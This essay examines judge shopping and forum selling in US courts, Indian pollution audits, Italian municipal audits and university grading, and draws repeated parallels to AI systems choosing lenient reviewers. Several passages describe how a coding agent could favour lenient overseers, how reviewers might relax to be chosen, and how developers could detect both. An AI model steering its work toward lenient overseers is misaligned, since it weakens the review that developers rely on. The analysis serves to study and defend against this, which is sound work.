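The researchers illustrated the model with *ω* = 1/2, *N* = 2, *μ*L = 1/8, *μ*H = 2/8, *k* = 0.05 and a Waco prize of 1. If the prize elsewhere is 1.2, the right side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05. Before the order, *ρ* was 1 and the left side was 0.0625, so Waco was slightly better. After the order, *ρ* is 1/10, so the left side falls to 0.00625 and the plaintiff files elsewhere. With these values, the order changes the plaintiff's choice for any outside prize between about 1.11 and 1.22.

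Some suits are no longer filed at all. A defendant will pay to settle only if the plaintiff would gain by going to trial, that is, only if *ωW* − (1 − *ω*)*μN* − *c*P is at least zero. Suppose the patent is worth more, so that *N* is 3, and the plaintiff's legal costs are 0.25. A trial is then worth 0.06 to the plaintiff with Albright, −0.11 with a randomly drawn judge in his district, and −0.03 in the court with the prize of 1.2. This plaintiff would sue only if sure of getting Albright. Under the model, then, owners of valuable but vulnerable patents should be among the first to leave.

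Random assignment can change where plaintiffs file in this model because they give something up by choosing Waco. If no other court offered a larger prize, the right side would be zero or less, and a plaintiff with a case worth filing would prefer Waco for even a small chance of getting Albright. A coding agent that gives up nothing by choosing one pool of reviewers over another is in much the same position, so even under random assignment it would gain by choosing the pool with the lenient reviewer.

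### Who left, and what they had been getting

Firms that specialise in asserting patents and make no products had filed about 80% of the Waco cases. Their filings fell by about 72%, almost the same as the overall drop, so they accounted for most of the decline but were not much more likely to leave than other plaintiffs. The specialist firms that continued to file were larger on average. Most plaintiffs who had filed in Waco before the order did not file there again during the study, and those who stayed filed less often.

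The patents changed too, broadly as the model predicts. A patent's family is the set of related patents its owner holds, often in several countries, and a large family suggests a valuable invention. The average family size fell from 7.5 to 5.3. The patents in later suits had also gone through fewer requests for continued examination, which the researchers take as a sign of an applicant pushing past the patent office's objections. But several other measures of value and quality showed no clear change, including the overall approval rate of the examiner who granted the patent, a rough measure of the examiner's leniency.

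What happened to the missing suits is less clear. Ganglmair and colleagues found no obvious rise in filings elsewhere by October 2023. An earlier study by two of them estimated that, without Albright, about a third of the suits filed under him would not have existed and the rest would have gone to other courts. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) reported that patent plaintiffs had moved to another federal court in Texas. Some of them may have needed time to find a substitute.

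The random draw also lets us compare Albright with his colleagues on similar cases. He received 34 of the 198 cases compared. He scheduled trials about 212 days earlier than the other judges did, and hearings on the meaning of the patent's terms about 100 days earlier. These estimates come from only 27 and 35 cases, respectively, but the differences are large, and his schedules were about the same before and after the order.

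An early trial date helps patent owners because it can prevent experts from reviewing a weak patent. A defendant can ask a board at the patent office to reconsider whether the patent is valid, but the review takes about 18 months, and the board often declines to do one if the trial would come first.

The evidence on motions is much weaker. In 34 cases before Albright, no defendant asked him to pause the case for a patent office review or to rule that the patent covered something ineligible, such as an abstract idea. In 164 cases before the other judges, defendants made three requests to pause and four for an ineligibility ruling. Ganglmair and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, though only marginally for requests to pause. But if Albright's defendants had made these requests at the same rates as the others, there would still have been a 53% chance of seeing no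 requests to pause and a 43% chance of seeing none for an ineligibility ruling. Transfer requests and settlement rates did not differ clearly.

The study shows that plaintiffs valued this judge highly and that he offered them a favourable procedure, but not that he gave them lenient verdicts, because the researchers did not compare how the judges ruled on validity or infringement. An early trial is not in itself a mistake. An AI might likewise favour an overseer for being quick, or for not calling in a second reviewer, even if that overseer's verdicts were no more lenient than others'.

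Helmers and Love received funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which are often sued over patents. This is a reason to treat their interpretation with care, but the fall in filings is large, and others can check it in court records.

### Texas against the federal government

We can only infer patent owners' motives from what they did, but the State of Texas has been more open about its reasons. In 2023, Judge Drew Tipton asked a lawyer for the state why it had filed an immigration case in Victoria, a small city where he heard the civil cases. Nair (2025) reports in *Get in, Litigants* that the lawyer answered, "quite frankly, Your Honor, because of our experience with you". Texas sued the federal government more than fifty times between January 2021 and October 2024, and filed almost two-thirds of those cases in divisions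 where one judge handled at least 95% of the work.

In *Brief of Professor Stephen I. Vladeck as Amicus Curiae*, submitted to the Supreme Court in 2022, the law professor examines the first twenty of these suits that Texas's attorney general filed in the state. He reports that Texas never took more than a 5% risk of drawing a judge appointed by a Democratic president. Nineteen of the twenty cases were before Republican appointees.

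He also considered more innocent explanations, such as Texas preferring to file in its own capital, where most Texans live, or near the border for immigration cases. Texas filed nothing in Austin, the capital, where an Obama appointee took half of the new cases. Only three suits went to a division serving any of the state's ten largest cities. Texas did not file its immigration cases near the border either. When the Biden administration tried to end a programme that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico, Texas sued in Amarillo, more than 400 miles from the border, although the programme held its hearings in three border cities that had federal courts.

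In one case, Texas tried to change judges after its suit was assigned. It filed in January 2022 in Amarillo, where Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk received 95% of new civil cases, but it drew Barbara Lynn, a Clinton appointee. Texas had listed no related cases when it filed, but it then submitted a new form stating that the suit was related to one already before Kacsmaryk. Lynn kept the case. A few months earlier, Texas had listed no related cases when it sued in Victoria over the border wall, although another state agency had a very similar suit pending in McAllen. Linking related cases saves work, but it also gave Texas a way to influence which judge heard its suits, in addition to choosing where to file.

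Vladeck was urging the Court to rule against Texas, so his choice of evidence deserves some scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, checked his list and found that only two divisions, Victoria and Galveston, strictly had a single judge at the time. A report by the American Bar Association (2023) counted seven of Texas's suits in single-judge divisions and eight in divisions with two judges. The "single-judge" label is therefore partly wrong, but Vladeck's argument mostly holds, because a random draw between two judges doesn't protect the defendant if both suit the plaintiff.

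Democratic states also looked for friendly courts when they sued the first Trump administration, but they had less control over which judge they got. By Vladeck's count, 20 of their 85 cases went to Republican appointees, and the courthouses they favoured, in the San Francisco area and Manhattan, had 18 and 37 judges respectively. CBS News' *The courts where nationwide injunctions are originating* found that Victoria and Amarillo were the first and third most common places to challenge Biden's policies, whereas challengers to Trump favoured larger courts.

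Opportunity may explain part of this difference. The Texas Tribune reported that Trump appointed judges in seven single-judge divisions in Texas during his first term. The Brennan Center's *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025) says that liberal plaintiffs have fewer such divisions to choose from. It also gives examples of the trouble plaintiffs will take to reach a favourable judge. An anti-abortion organisation based in Tennessee incorporated itself in Amarillo, then sued there to overturn the approval of an abortion drug.

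Defenders of single-judge divisions point out that they are not new. McConnell (2025), in *Single-Minded Criticism of Single-Judge Divisions*, notes that one judge heard every federal case in Texas from 1845 to 1857. But plaintiffs who sued in Texas then could not choose between federal judges, because the state had only one. Vladeck, in *The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions*, accepts that no statute forbids these divisions but objects to how repeat litigants use them.

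It is harder to say how much Texas gained. The state won many of these cases, often with orders that blocked a policy nationwide, but it also chose which policies to challenge, so its success rate may partly reflect the strength of those cases rather than the choice of judge. The judges did not always side with the challengers. In 2023 Kacsmaryk upheld a Biden administration rule on retirement investments that several states had challenged.

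Comparing rulings on the same policy is more informative, though still not conclusive. Tipton blocked the administration's guidelines on which immigrants to arrest and deport first, while a federal appeals court in another region allowed them. But the appeals court overturned a trial judge who had also blocked them, so Tipton was not the only judge willing to block them.

### Large bankruptcies

Judge shopping is possible even when a court assigns cases at random. In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a company usually keeps operating while it reorganises its debts under a judge's supervision. Ganglmair and colleagues cite Theodore Eisenberg and Lynn LoPucki (1999) and Adam Levitin (2023) as compelling evidence that judge shopping concentrates these cases in a few courts. Levitin argued that companies were also influencing which judge they got.

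Niklas Hüther and Kristoph Kleiner examined corporate bankruptcies from 2010 to 2020 and found that the assignment of judges was predictable. Kleiner told the Kelley School of Business, where he teaches, that sophisticated lawyers and investors "routinely exploit this predictability" to improve their chances of getting a judge they prefer. Yet when researchers contacted every US bankruptcy court, only one reported assigning cases non-randomly, according to a post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2022). Other studies had found that a company's characteristics did not predict its judge.

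These findings can all be true. Suppose judges take turns, and a lawyer who watches the docket can see whose turn is next. Over many cases, large and small companies might be spread evenly among the judges, so a check on company characteristics would find nothing wrong, even though a lawyer who can wait a day before filing could still choose the judge. A test of whether a feedback pipeline assigns overseers at random should therefore cover both whether each overseer receives a similar mix of work and whether the AI can predict its overseer before it submits.

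### When the government chooses who reviews it

Patent owners and the State of Texas wanted a court to act against someone else. An AI that picks its overseer is itself under review, so a closer parallel is a government agency that influences which court reviews its own conduct. Mead argues in *Executive Branch Forum Shopping* (2025) that this practice has received far too little attention.

His main example is the Trump administration's use in 2025 of the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century wartime law, to deport Venezuelan men. The Supreme Court ruled that detainees could challenge their removal, but only in the district where they were detained. A judge in the Southern District of Texas then temporarily barred the government from removing anyone detained there under the Act. The government planned to deport a group of men and moved them to the Northern District, where a judge had declined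 to issue such an order. The Supreme Court stepped in overnight to stop the deportations. Even if every other district protected detainees, the government could avoid those orders by holding people in the one that did not.

Speed can also influence which court hears a case. Immigration officers arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a lawful permanent resident, in New York at 8:35 one evening in March 2025. They took him to New Jersey at about two in the morning and to Louisiana a few hours later. His lawyers filed a challenge during the night, but the government argued that they had used the wrong court because he had already left New York, and that only a Louisiana court could hear the case.

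Mead infers the government's motive mostly from the order of events, and agencies can have other reasons to move detainees, such as a shortage of space. The inference is strongest for the Alien Enemies Act transfers, because they came so soon after the protective orders and took detainees to the only district that had refused to issue such an order.

He gives two reasons to worry more about this kind of forum shopping than about forum shopping by plaintiffs. A judge can often transfer a case if the plaintiff has chosen an unsuitable court, but has much less freedom to do so when the law gives only one court the power to hear it. When one plaintiff loses, others can usually challenge the same policy elsewhere, whereas an agency that steers every challenge to one court may need to win only once.

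Agencies can also influence which court reviews their decisions. Under some laws, challenges to an agency's general rules go to one court and challenges to its individual decisions go to another, so an agency that can act in either form can choose its court by choosing the form. Under others, the court depends on which statute the agency relied on. In a 1995 case about the US Food and Drug Administration, an appeals court determined jurisdiction by the statute the agency had cited, even though the agency could arguably have used another that would have sent the case elsewhere. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court interpreted the Clean Air Act in a way that limits the Environmental Protection Agency's control over where its decisions are reviewed, partly out of concern about "gamesmanship".

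## Do overseers become more lenient when they depend on being chosen?

Some courts and judges try to attract cases by adopting practices that favour the people who choose where to file, as Albright did in Waco. Legal scholars call this forum selling. In *Forum Selling*, Klerman and Reilly (2016) argue that it is the main problem with forum shopping, because the freedom to choose a court gives some judges a reason to change how they run theirs.

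They argue that a judge's incentives depend on who chooses the court. The plaintiff picks the court alone, and the defendant usually has to fight the case there, so a judge who wants more cases needs to please plaintiffs and loses no business by displeasing defendants. But companies often agree in a contract which court will hear any dispute, and both then gain from an efficient, unbiased court because it makes the deal worth more. New York attracted contract cases with a commercial division that offered expert judges and streamlined procedures. So competition between overseers need not produce leniency if the people whom a lenient verdict would hurt also have a say in the choice.

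The argument also holds if only a few judges want more cases. Klerman and Reilly accept that most judges don't want more work, but if plaintiffs can file almost anywhere, one willing court can draw cases from the whole country. In the first half of 2015, one court out of 94 received 44% of new patent suits in the United States. This could have happened even if the other 93 had done nothing to attract cases. Similarly, if an AI sent much of its work to one lenient reviewer, a developer would miss this by checking only that reviewers were strict on average, without weighting each one by how much work they received.

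### How a rural court attracted the country's patent cases

That court was the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology industry. In 2003 it was still not among the ten most popular districts for patent suits. Patent owners could choose it because, from 1988 until a Supreme Court ruling in 2017, they could sue a company with nationwide sales in almost any district. T. John Ward, who became a judge there in 1999, told a newspaper that "when I came to the bench, I sought out patent cases". Gugliuzza and Anderson report in *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* that patent filings in the district rose from 32 in 2002 to more than 200 in 2006, and to over 2,500 in 2015.

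Ward could not offer patent owners more favourable patent law. A single appeals court, the Federal Circuit, hears patent appeals from every district, so all trial courts follow the same rules about what makes a patent valid. Anderson (2015) argues in *Court Competition for Patent Cases* that this made procedural differences more important and that trial courts compete mainly through them. Appeals courts also give trial judges a lot of freedom over procedure, so they seldom correct procedural decisions. Klerman and Reilly collected figures on how the district differed from others.

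| | Eastern District of Texas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Patent cases that ended in summary judgment, 2000 to mid-2015 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Defendants' success rate when asking for summary judgment that a patent is invalid | 18% | 31% nationwide |
| Patent cases that went to trial | 8% | 2.8% nationwide |
| Jury trials that patent owners won | 72% | 61% nationwide |
| Average number of defendants in a patent case, 2010 | 13 | 3.5 to 3.9 in three other popular districts |
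| Success rate of requests to pause a case while the patent office reconsiders the patent | About a third | Over half nationwide |

A judge can grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Patent owners win more than 60% of trials but only 29% of granted summary judgments, so a court that rarely grants them helps patent owners. The Eastern District required patent litigants, but not other litigants, to send the judge a letter asking for permission before they could request summary judgment.

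Plaintiffs could also choose their judge by selecting one of the district's divisions from a menu in the electronic filing system, since a public order listed each judge's chance of getting the case. Under the 2009 order, Ward received every patent case from Texarkana but only 10% of its other civil cases. Klerman and Reilly point out that this arrangement helped the judges agree, because those who disliked patent cases could support rules that attracted such cases and leave the work to someone else.

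The Federal Circuit and Congress had limited success in correcting the district. In 2008 the Federal Circuit ordered it to transfer a case that had no relevant connection to the area. In a later case, the district treated 75,000 pages of documents as a local connection because the patent owner's lawyers had scanned them and sent them to an office in Texas. The Federal Circuit rejected this too. Yet the share of patent cases the district transferred fell from 9% in 2000–2008 to 5% between 2009 and mid-2015, although the rulings may also have deterred some plaintiffs with no connection to the district. In 2011 Congress stopped patent owners from suing unrelated companies together, but the district's judges began combining the separate suits for every stage before trial.

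Speed can't fully explain the district's popularity, because its share of patent suits more than doubled while its median time to trial rose from 1.8 years in 2000–2007 to 2.3 years in the period to mid-2015. The district's defenders say that it attracted cases by being expert and predictable as well as fast. Some of its practices predated the patent boom, and most have an innocent explanation when considered individually.

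A better test is whether the other side would choose the same court. A company that expects a patent owner to sue it can sue first and ask a court to rule that it has done nothing wrong. In 2012 and 2013, companies brought 37 such suits against patent owners based only in the Eastern District. They could certainly have filed all of them there, but they filed only two, while a quarter of ordinary patent suits went to the district over the same period. The sample is small, and some of the companies may have preferred a court near home, but a court that both sides considered fair should have attracted more than two of these suits. One could test an AI's favourite reviewer in the same way, by checking whether people who want to find faults in the AI's work would choose that reviewer too.

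### Why a judge would want more work

Federal judges have life tenure and a fixed salary, so a larger caseload brings them no extra pay. Gugliuzza and Anderson identify seven other motives:

- interest or experience in the subject
- the appeal of well-argued cases compared with routine ones
- prestige
- a wish to shape the law
- income for local lawyers and businesses
- extra resources for the court
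- job prospects after leaving the bench

Ward himself gave the first of these explanations, adding that nothing would be worse than trying only injury claims by railway workers. Patent trials also brought in substantial money for a small town. A hotel manager said that a single trial had brought in 90% of one month's business. Three of the district's twelve judges left for private practice in under four years, compared with about 4% of federal judges over the four decades to 2009.

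Klerman and Reilly doubt that Ward foresaw these benefits when he began. They think it more likely that the judges were reluctant to lose patent cases once the town and its lawyers relied on them. They leave open whether the judges knew that this reluctance was affecting their decisions. Similarly, an overseer may become more lenient without intending to, and an AI may come to favor lenient overseers without intending to.

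Other judges have reacted to popularity in the opposite way. Patent owners favoured the Eastern District of Virginia in the late 1990s, until the extra cases threatened its reputation for speed. Its judges then transferred more cases elsewhere and began assigning cases across the whole district, which ended judge shopping. In Delaware, the chief judge ordered plaintiffs to disclose who was financing their suits, and patent filings fell by more than 30% over the next five months, though Gugliuzza and Anderson aren't certain that he meant to deter plaintiffs. Still, some overseers would rather not be chosen, and they have no reason to become more lenient.

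### The ordinary win rate

One objection is that patent owners didn't win very often in the Eastern District. *Patent Cases Pour into East Texas* (Bounds, 2014) cited an analysis by the legal data company Lex Machina, which found that patent owners had won 2.43% of the district's completed patent cases and defendants 2.45%. The rest had settled or been dismissed. Alan Albright, who became the judge in Waco four years later, was among the lawyers who told Bounds that the district gave people a fair trial.

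However, it may be unusual for patent owners to win half of the decided cases. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite a study of suits from 2008 and 2009 in which patent owners won 45% of the time in the Eastern District and 26% overall. Another study, which shared an author with the first, found no significant difference. Klerman and Reilly give more weight to the first study because it counted refusals of summary judgment, which were one of the main ways the district helped patent owners.

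More importantly, about 95% of the cases in Lex Machina's figures had no winner. As a made-up example, suppose a patent owner has a 5% chance of winning $1 million at trial. If the judge is sure to end the case by summary judgment after the defendant has spent $200,000, the defendant would pay up to $200,000 to settle at the start. If the case is sure to go to trial and a full defence costs $2 million, the defendant would pay up to $2.05 million. So if the patent owner can make the threat of a trial believable, a court's procedures can be worth a great deal to a plaintiff who never wins a judgment there.

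Many plaintiffs seem to have used the district this way. Most of its patent suits came from firms that make no products. Gugliuzza and Anderson describe a common strategy among these firms: sue, spend as little as possible, avoid an early dismissal, settle for less than the cost of a defence, and move on to the next company. A court that suits this strategy will attract weak cases, and those that reach a verdict will lower the plaintiffs' win rate there. Anderson notes that patent owners had their highest success rate in the neighbouring Northern District of Texas, yet preferred to file in the Eastern. One would expect this if they wanted settlements.

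The reply is plausible but unproven, because nobody in these studies measured the strength of the cases that settled.

### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

The Texas evidence doesn't show how much the judges affected the outcomes and how much the plaintiffs did by choosing what to file. An experiment can separate the two effects by randomly assigning which overseers depend on being chosen. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

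Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified private auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

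The researchers and the regulator took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits, and changed the system for a random half of them. The experiment covered 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
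- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also repeated readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors were evidently making up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

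The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported them honestly.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports from the two groups of plants and found that the same firm reported higher pollution where the new system applied. Much of the leniency therefore came from the system the auditors worked under, and the improvement was not just due to more honest firms getting the work.

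The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with repeat visits. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has a reason to skip them, whether it was chosen or assigned. Evidence from outside the randomized comparison suggests that paying for accuracy in the second year helped further. So a developer who copied only the random assignment of auditors shouldn't expect an 80% reduction.

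Even the full package did not end false reporting. Auditors working under it placed 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, while only 14% of readings from the repeat visits fell there.

### Auditors who work for the mayor

Italy made a similar change for every municipality in most of its regions. Professional auditors review municipal budgets, and until 2011 the mayor could choose them. During the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a random draw. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015, and mayors could not influence the date. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses this timing to study the effects of the change. It compares municipalities that already had a randomly drawn auditor with others that were still waiting for one.

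Before the reform, mayors tended to choose auditors they knew. 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, 57% received a second term, and 7% had the same surname as a local politician. After the reform, each figure was about 1% or less.

With a randomly drawn auditor, municipalities improved their net budget surplus by 8% and spent 9% more on repaying debt. They did this by collecting over 20% more in local property tax, apparently because they pursued owners who had not been paying. They did not cut spending or raise tax rates. The improvement was larger in places with many undeclared buildings.

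These results measure municipal finances, not the accuracy of the audits. The national government wanted healthier budgets, but the improvement is only indirect evidence that the earlier auditors had been lenient. Finances improved most where auditors had been most at risk of being too close to the mayor, so leniency is a likely explanation.

Vannutelli also looked at why the random draw helped. The reform brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, who made up around 60% of the pool. In small municipalities, most of the improvement came from places that drew one of these newcomers, which suggests that the people mayors used to choose were part of the problem. But finances also improved considerably in municipalities with more than 5,000 inhabitants, which could only draw auditors with previous municipal experience. Their pool was unchanged, so something about the relationship between mayors and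 auditors must have changed.

Distance was one such change, as the gains came mainly from places where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. Another was the end of reappointment. Before the reform, an auditor in a first term hoped for a second and so had a reason to please the mayor, while one in a second term had less to gain. The reform did more good in municipalities where the last auditor the mayor chose had been in a first term. Vannutelli calls this evidence suggestive, but it is the most direct sign in her study that wanting to be chosen again makes an overseer more lenient.

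Letting mayors choose their auditors may also have had some value. Vannutelli reports that the effects were larger with more expert auditors, and she sees a possible trade-off between bias and information. Mayors may have known things about an auditor's competence that play no part in a random draw. In 2019, large municipalities negotiated with the national government and regained the power to appoint the head of the audit committee.

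### Students and lenient graders

University instructors are overseers whom students can choose. In spring 2025, one instructor of an introductory economics course at North Carolina State University gave A's to 17% of the class, while another instructor of the same course gave them to more than 80%. Morrill (2026) uses this example in *Degrading the Grade* to introduce a model of why instructors who know the right standard would still depart from it.

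In the model, an instructor chooses *g*, the share of students who get an A, and the right share is one half. Leniency earns better student evaluations, which matter to the instructor with weight *α*. It also attracts students, at a rate *δ*. Each extra student costs the instructor *γ*, which is negative for someone who wants a bigger class. Together these give the instructor a bias:

*b* = *α* − *δγ*

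Two other forces affect how far the instructor follows this bias. Conscientiousness, *μ*, pulls towards the right standard. The effort of grading, *θ*, pushes away from it, because it is easier to grade a test that nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails than one that splits the class. The instructor's best choice is then

*g* = 1/2 + *b*/(*μ* − 2*θ*)

For example, if *μ* − 2*θ* is 1, an instructor with a bias of 0.3 gives 80% A's and one with a bias of −0.3 gives 20%. Both know that the right figure is 50%. Their average is 50%, so a head of department who looked only at the average would see no problem.

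The model assumes that students reward leniency, and Morrill cites evidence that they do. One study found that student evaluations correlate about three times as strongly with an instructor's leniency as with how much their students learn. Others found that students choose courses partly by how generously the instructors grade. Instructors seem to respond to enrollment. Researchers who modelled course choices at the University of Kentucky estimated that professors raise grades when too few students sign up and lower them when too many do. This estimate depends on the structure of their model, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but it fits the pattern among judges, some of whom courted patent owners while others turned them away.

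Morrill also shows that, in the model, telling students how each instructor grades widens the differences between instructors. A company might publish its reviewers' approval rates hoping to embarrass the lenient ones, but if agents choose the reviewers, they could use those rates to find the lenient ones.

### Selection and adaptation

Verdicts can become more lenient on average in two ways. In selection, the AI sends more of its work to overseers who were already lenient. In adaptation, overseers become more lenient because being chosen matters to them. If overseer *i* receives a share *s* of the work and approves a fraction *a* of it, and these later become *s*′ and *a*′, the change in the overall approval rate is

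Σ*i* (*s*′ − *s*) · *a* + Σ*i* *s*′ · (*a*′ − *a*)

The first sum is selection and the second is adaptation. In the earlier example, three overseers approve 60%, 70% and 90% of the same work. After five rounds of training, the AI sends them 9%, 20% and 71% of its work, and selection alone has raised the overall approval rate from 73% to 83%. If the overseers then notice where the work is going and begin to approve 75%, 80% and 92%, the overall rate rises to 88%, and the extra five points are adaptation.

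Selection acts only on existing differences between overseers, so it stops once the most lenient one has all the work. Adaptation can continue after that, and it can begin even when all the overseers are equally strict, if one relaxes a little to get more work and the rest follow. A developer can measure adaptation by regularly giving every overseer the same set of work, including some with known faults. An overseer that starts to approve faults it used to catch has adapted. If its verdicts on this set stay the same while its share of the real work grows, the cause is selection.

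An AI evaluator with fixed weights and instructions has no income or reputation to protect, and it will not become more lenient because an AI keeps choosing it. But the people who maintain it may make it more lenient. Suppose a company sells automated code review and charges for each use, and its customers' agents decide which review tool to call. A version that rejects a lot of work would lose requests to competitors. The company might respond by raising the threshold for reporting a fault, or by making a lighter check the default. Its staff could sincerely regard this as an improvement, because customers also have good reasons to want fewer false alarms. The company would be in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat under the old system.

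Overseers could also become more lenient without anyone deciding to relax the standard. Developers might retrain a judge model on signs of popularity, such as users' ratings of its reviews or how often agents come back to it. Being chosen would then be part of its reward, so training would push it towards leniency, just as it pushes the AI choosing overseers towards lenient ones. Each change would strengthen the other. This is a prediction from the incentives, but it doesn't require the judge model to want anything, as a judge might want interesting cases or a professor might want good evaluations. If the developers instead retrained it on work with known faults, they would reward accuracy, as the second-year fees did for the auditors in Gujarat.

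## What have courts done to stop judge shopping, and has it worked?

The 2022 order on Waco's patent cases took most new suits away from one sought-after judge, but it applied only to patent cases in one district. Courts and legislators have also tried to limit where plaintiffs can file, move cases after filing, and stop plaintiffs from refiling when they draw a judge they dislike.

### Limits on where plaintiffs can file

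In 2017, the Supreme Court ended patent owners' almost unlimited choice of where to sue. Under *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods*, they can sue a US company only in the state where it is incorporated or in a district where it has a regular place of business and has allegedly infringed the patent. They could no longer sue a US company in the Eastern District of Texas just because it sold products there.

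Patent filings there fell, but patent owners soon found another court. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *EDTX's Resurgence as the Top Patent Hot Spot* describes how the Western District, and Waco in particular, had taken the lead by 2021. This happened because Judge Alan Albright had sought out the cases himself, not because of the ruling. But the ruling didn't prevent it, because a company with a link to any part of the district, such as an office in Austin, could still be sued in Waco.

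CRS mentions a proposal to require that a lawsuit have a link to the division where it is filed, as well as to the district. This would have kept many suits against Austin companies out of Waco. It would do less to restrain the State of Texas, which can claim a connection to every division within its borders. It would also do less to stop an organisation from incorporating in the town where its preferred judge sits, as one anti-abortion group did in Amarillo.

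A strict venue rule can also let the other side choose the court. In Mead's example of the Alien Enemies Act, detainees had to sue where the government held them, so the government could choose the court by moving them. A venue rule prevents such choices only if neither side controls the fact that determines venue.

Two bills from 2023, both called the Stop Judge Shopping Act, would have avoided this problem by letting the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which assigns judges to cases at random, hear every suit to block a federal law. But if all such suits had to go there, the judges of one court would rule on every challenge to a national policy, and anyone who thought that court biased could not sue elsewhere.

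### Moving a case after filing

Clermont and Eisenberg found that transfers appear to reduce plaintiffs' chances of winning, but a request for transfer goes to the judge who already has the case. The Biden administration asked judges in single-judge divisions, including Matthew Kacsmaryk in Amarillo, to send certain cases to courthouses with more judges. None of these requests had succeeded by May 2023, according to *Democrats unveil another bill taking aim at judge shopping tactics*, an article on the website of Representative Ross, a Democrat.

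The judges may have refused these transfers for reasons other than wanting to keep the cases. Transfer decisions depend partly on the convenience of parties and witnesses, and a dispute over a national policy may have few witnesses for whom one city is better than another. But a defendant who believes the plaintiff picked a biased judge must still persuade that judge to give up the case. CRS describes an alternative that would let government defendants transfer some cases without the judge's approval. Nobody would then need to rule on the plaintiff's motives, but the government would gain some power to shop for a court itself.

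### District-wide draws

A district-wide draw includes every judge in the district, not just those in the division where the plaintiff files. In *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness*, written with the Brennan Center, Shanor (2023) points to two large districts that use this kind of draw wherever a plaintiff files, the Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri. Other districts use it for selected cases, such as patent suits and securities class actions in Northern California, most election cases in Montana, and suits involving the state in Maine.

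In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended district-wide draws for two kinds of civil suit:

- suits to block or compel the enforcement of a state law throughout the state
- suits to block or compel the enforcement of a federal law throughout the country

"Law" here includes regulations, policies and executive orders. The recommendation applies whether the plaintiff wants an injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something, or a declaratory judgment, which only settles what the law is. The reasoning in U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) is that having a case heard nearby matters less when the ruling will affect a whole state or country. Under the policy, a division's only judge could still receive every local injury claim.

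The committee behind the policy also issued broader guidance, *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (Van Tatenhove, 2024), which encouraged courts to avoid predictable assignments in all civil cases, including patent cases. Courts could draw judges from the whole district for all civil cases or only for certain categories, or have judges from other divisions share the work of a single-judge division. The guidance doesn't cover criminal cases and leaves bankruptcy for further study, although researchers have found signs of judge shopping there too.

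Plaintiffs could get around the policy by filing a suit for narrower relief in a single-judge division and asking for a nationwide injunction later. Van Tatenhove therefore suggested that they declare any such request on the form that opens the case, or prominently on a later motion. If the request came within 30 days, or before the case had made significant progress, the judge would return the case for random assignment among all the district's judges. A plaintiff who waited longer might still keep the original judge.

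### What the districts did with the policy

According to The Washington Times (2024), Judge Jeffrey Sutton at first told reporters that the policy would be mandatory, but the Conference later clarified that it was only a suggestion. Under the written guidance, courts "should" use district-wide draws, but they keep their legal discretion.

The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to adopt random case assignment. Its judges met on 27 March 2024, and two days later their chief judge, Godbey (2024), told the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, that the consensus was to change nothing "at this time". He had told Schumer a year earlier that he could not impose a new system alone, because the local rules leave the method to the district's judges as a group. So the judges whose cases would be redistributed had a say in whether to adopt random assignment.

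Unlike Northern Texas, the federal district court in Massachusetts acted against judge shopping in February 2025, a few weeks after plaintiffs filed a challenge there to the Trump administration's policy on birthright citizenship. CBS News reports that the court's new order requires random assignment for suits to block or compel a federal law nationwide. The state has two single-judge divisions, Springfield and Worcester, whose judges were appointed by Obama and Biden. Liberal plaintiffs might have used those divisions to choose their judge, as conservative plaintiffs were already doing in Northern Texas, which kept that option open.

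A binding national rule could have removed this imbalance. Shanor and the Brennan Center had proposed one in 2023 that would randomly assign any suit seeking relief beyond the district to one of the district's judges. They also offered a narrower version, which would apply only if at least one plaintiff was a government body, lived outside the division, or was a membership organisation with members outside it. Even this version would cover the State of Texas and a national association that set up an office in a convenient town.

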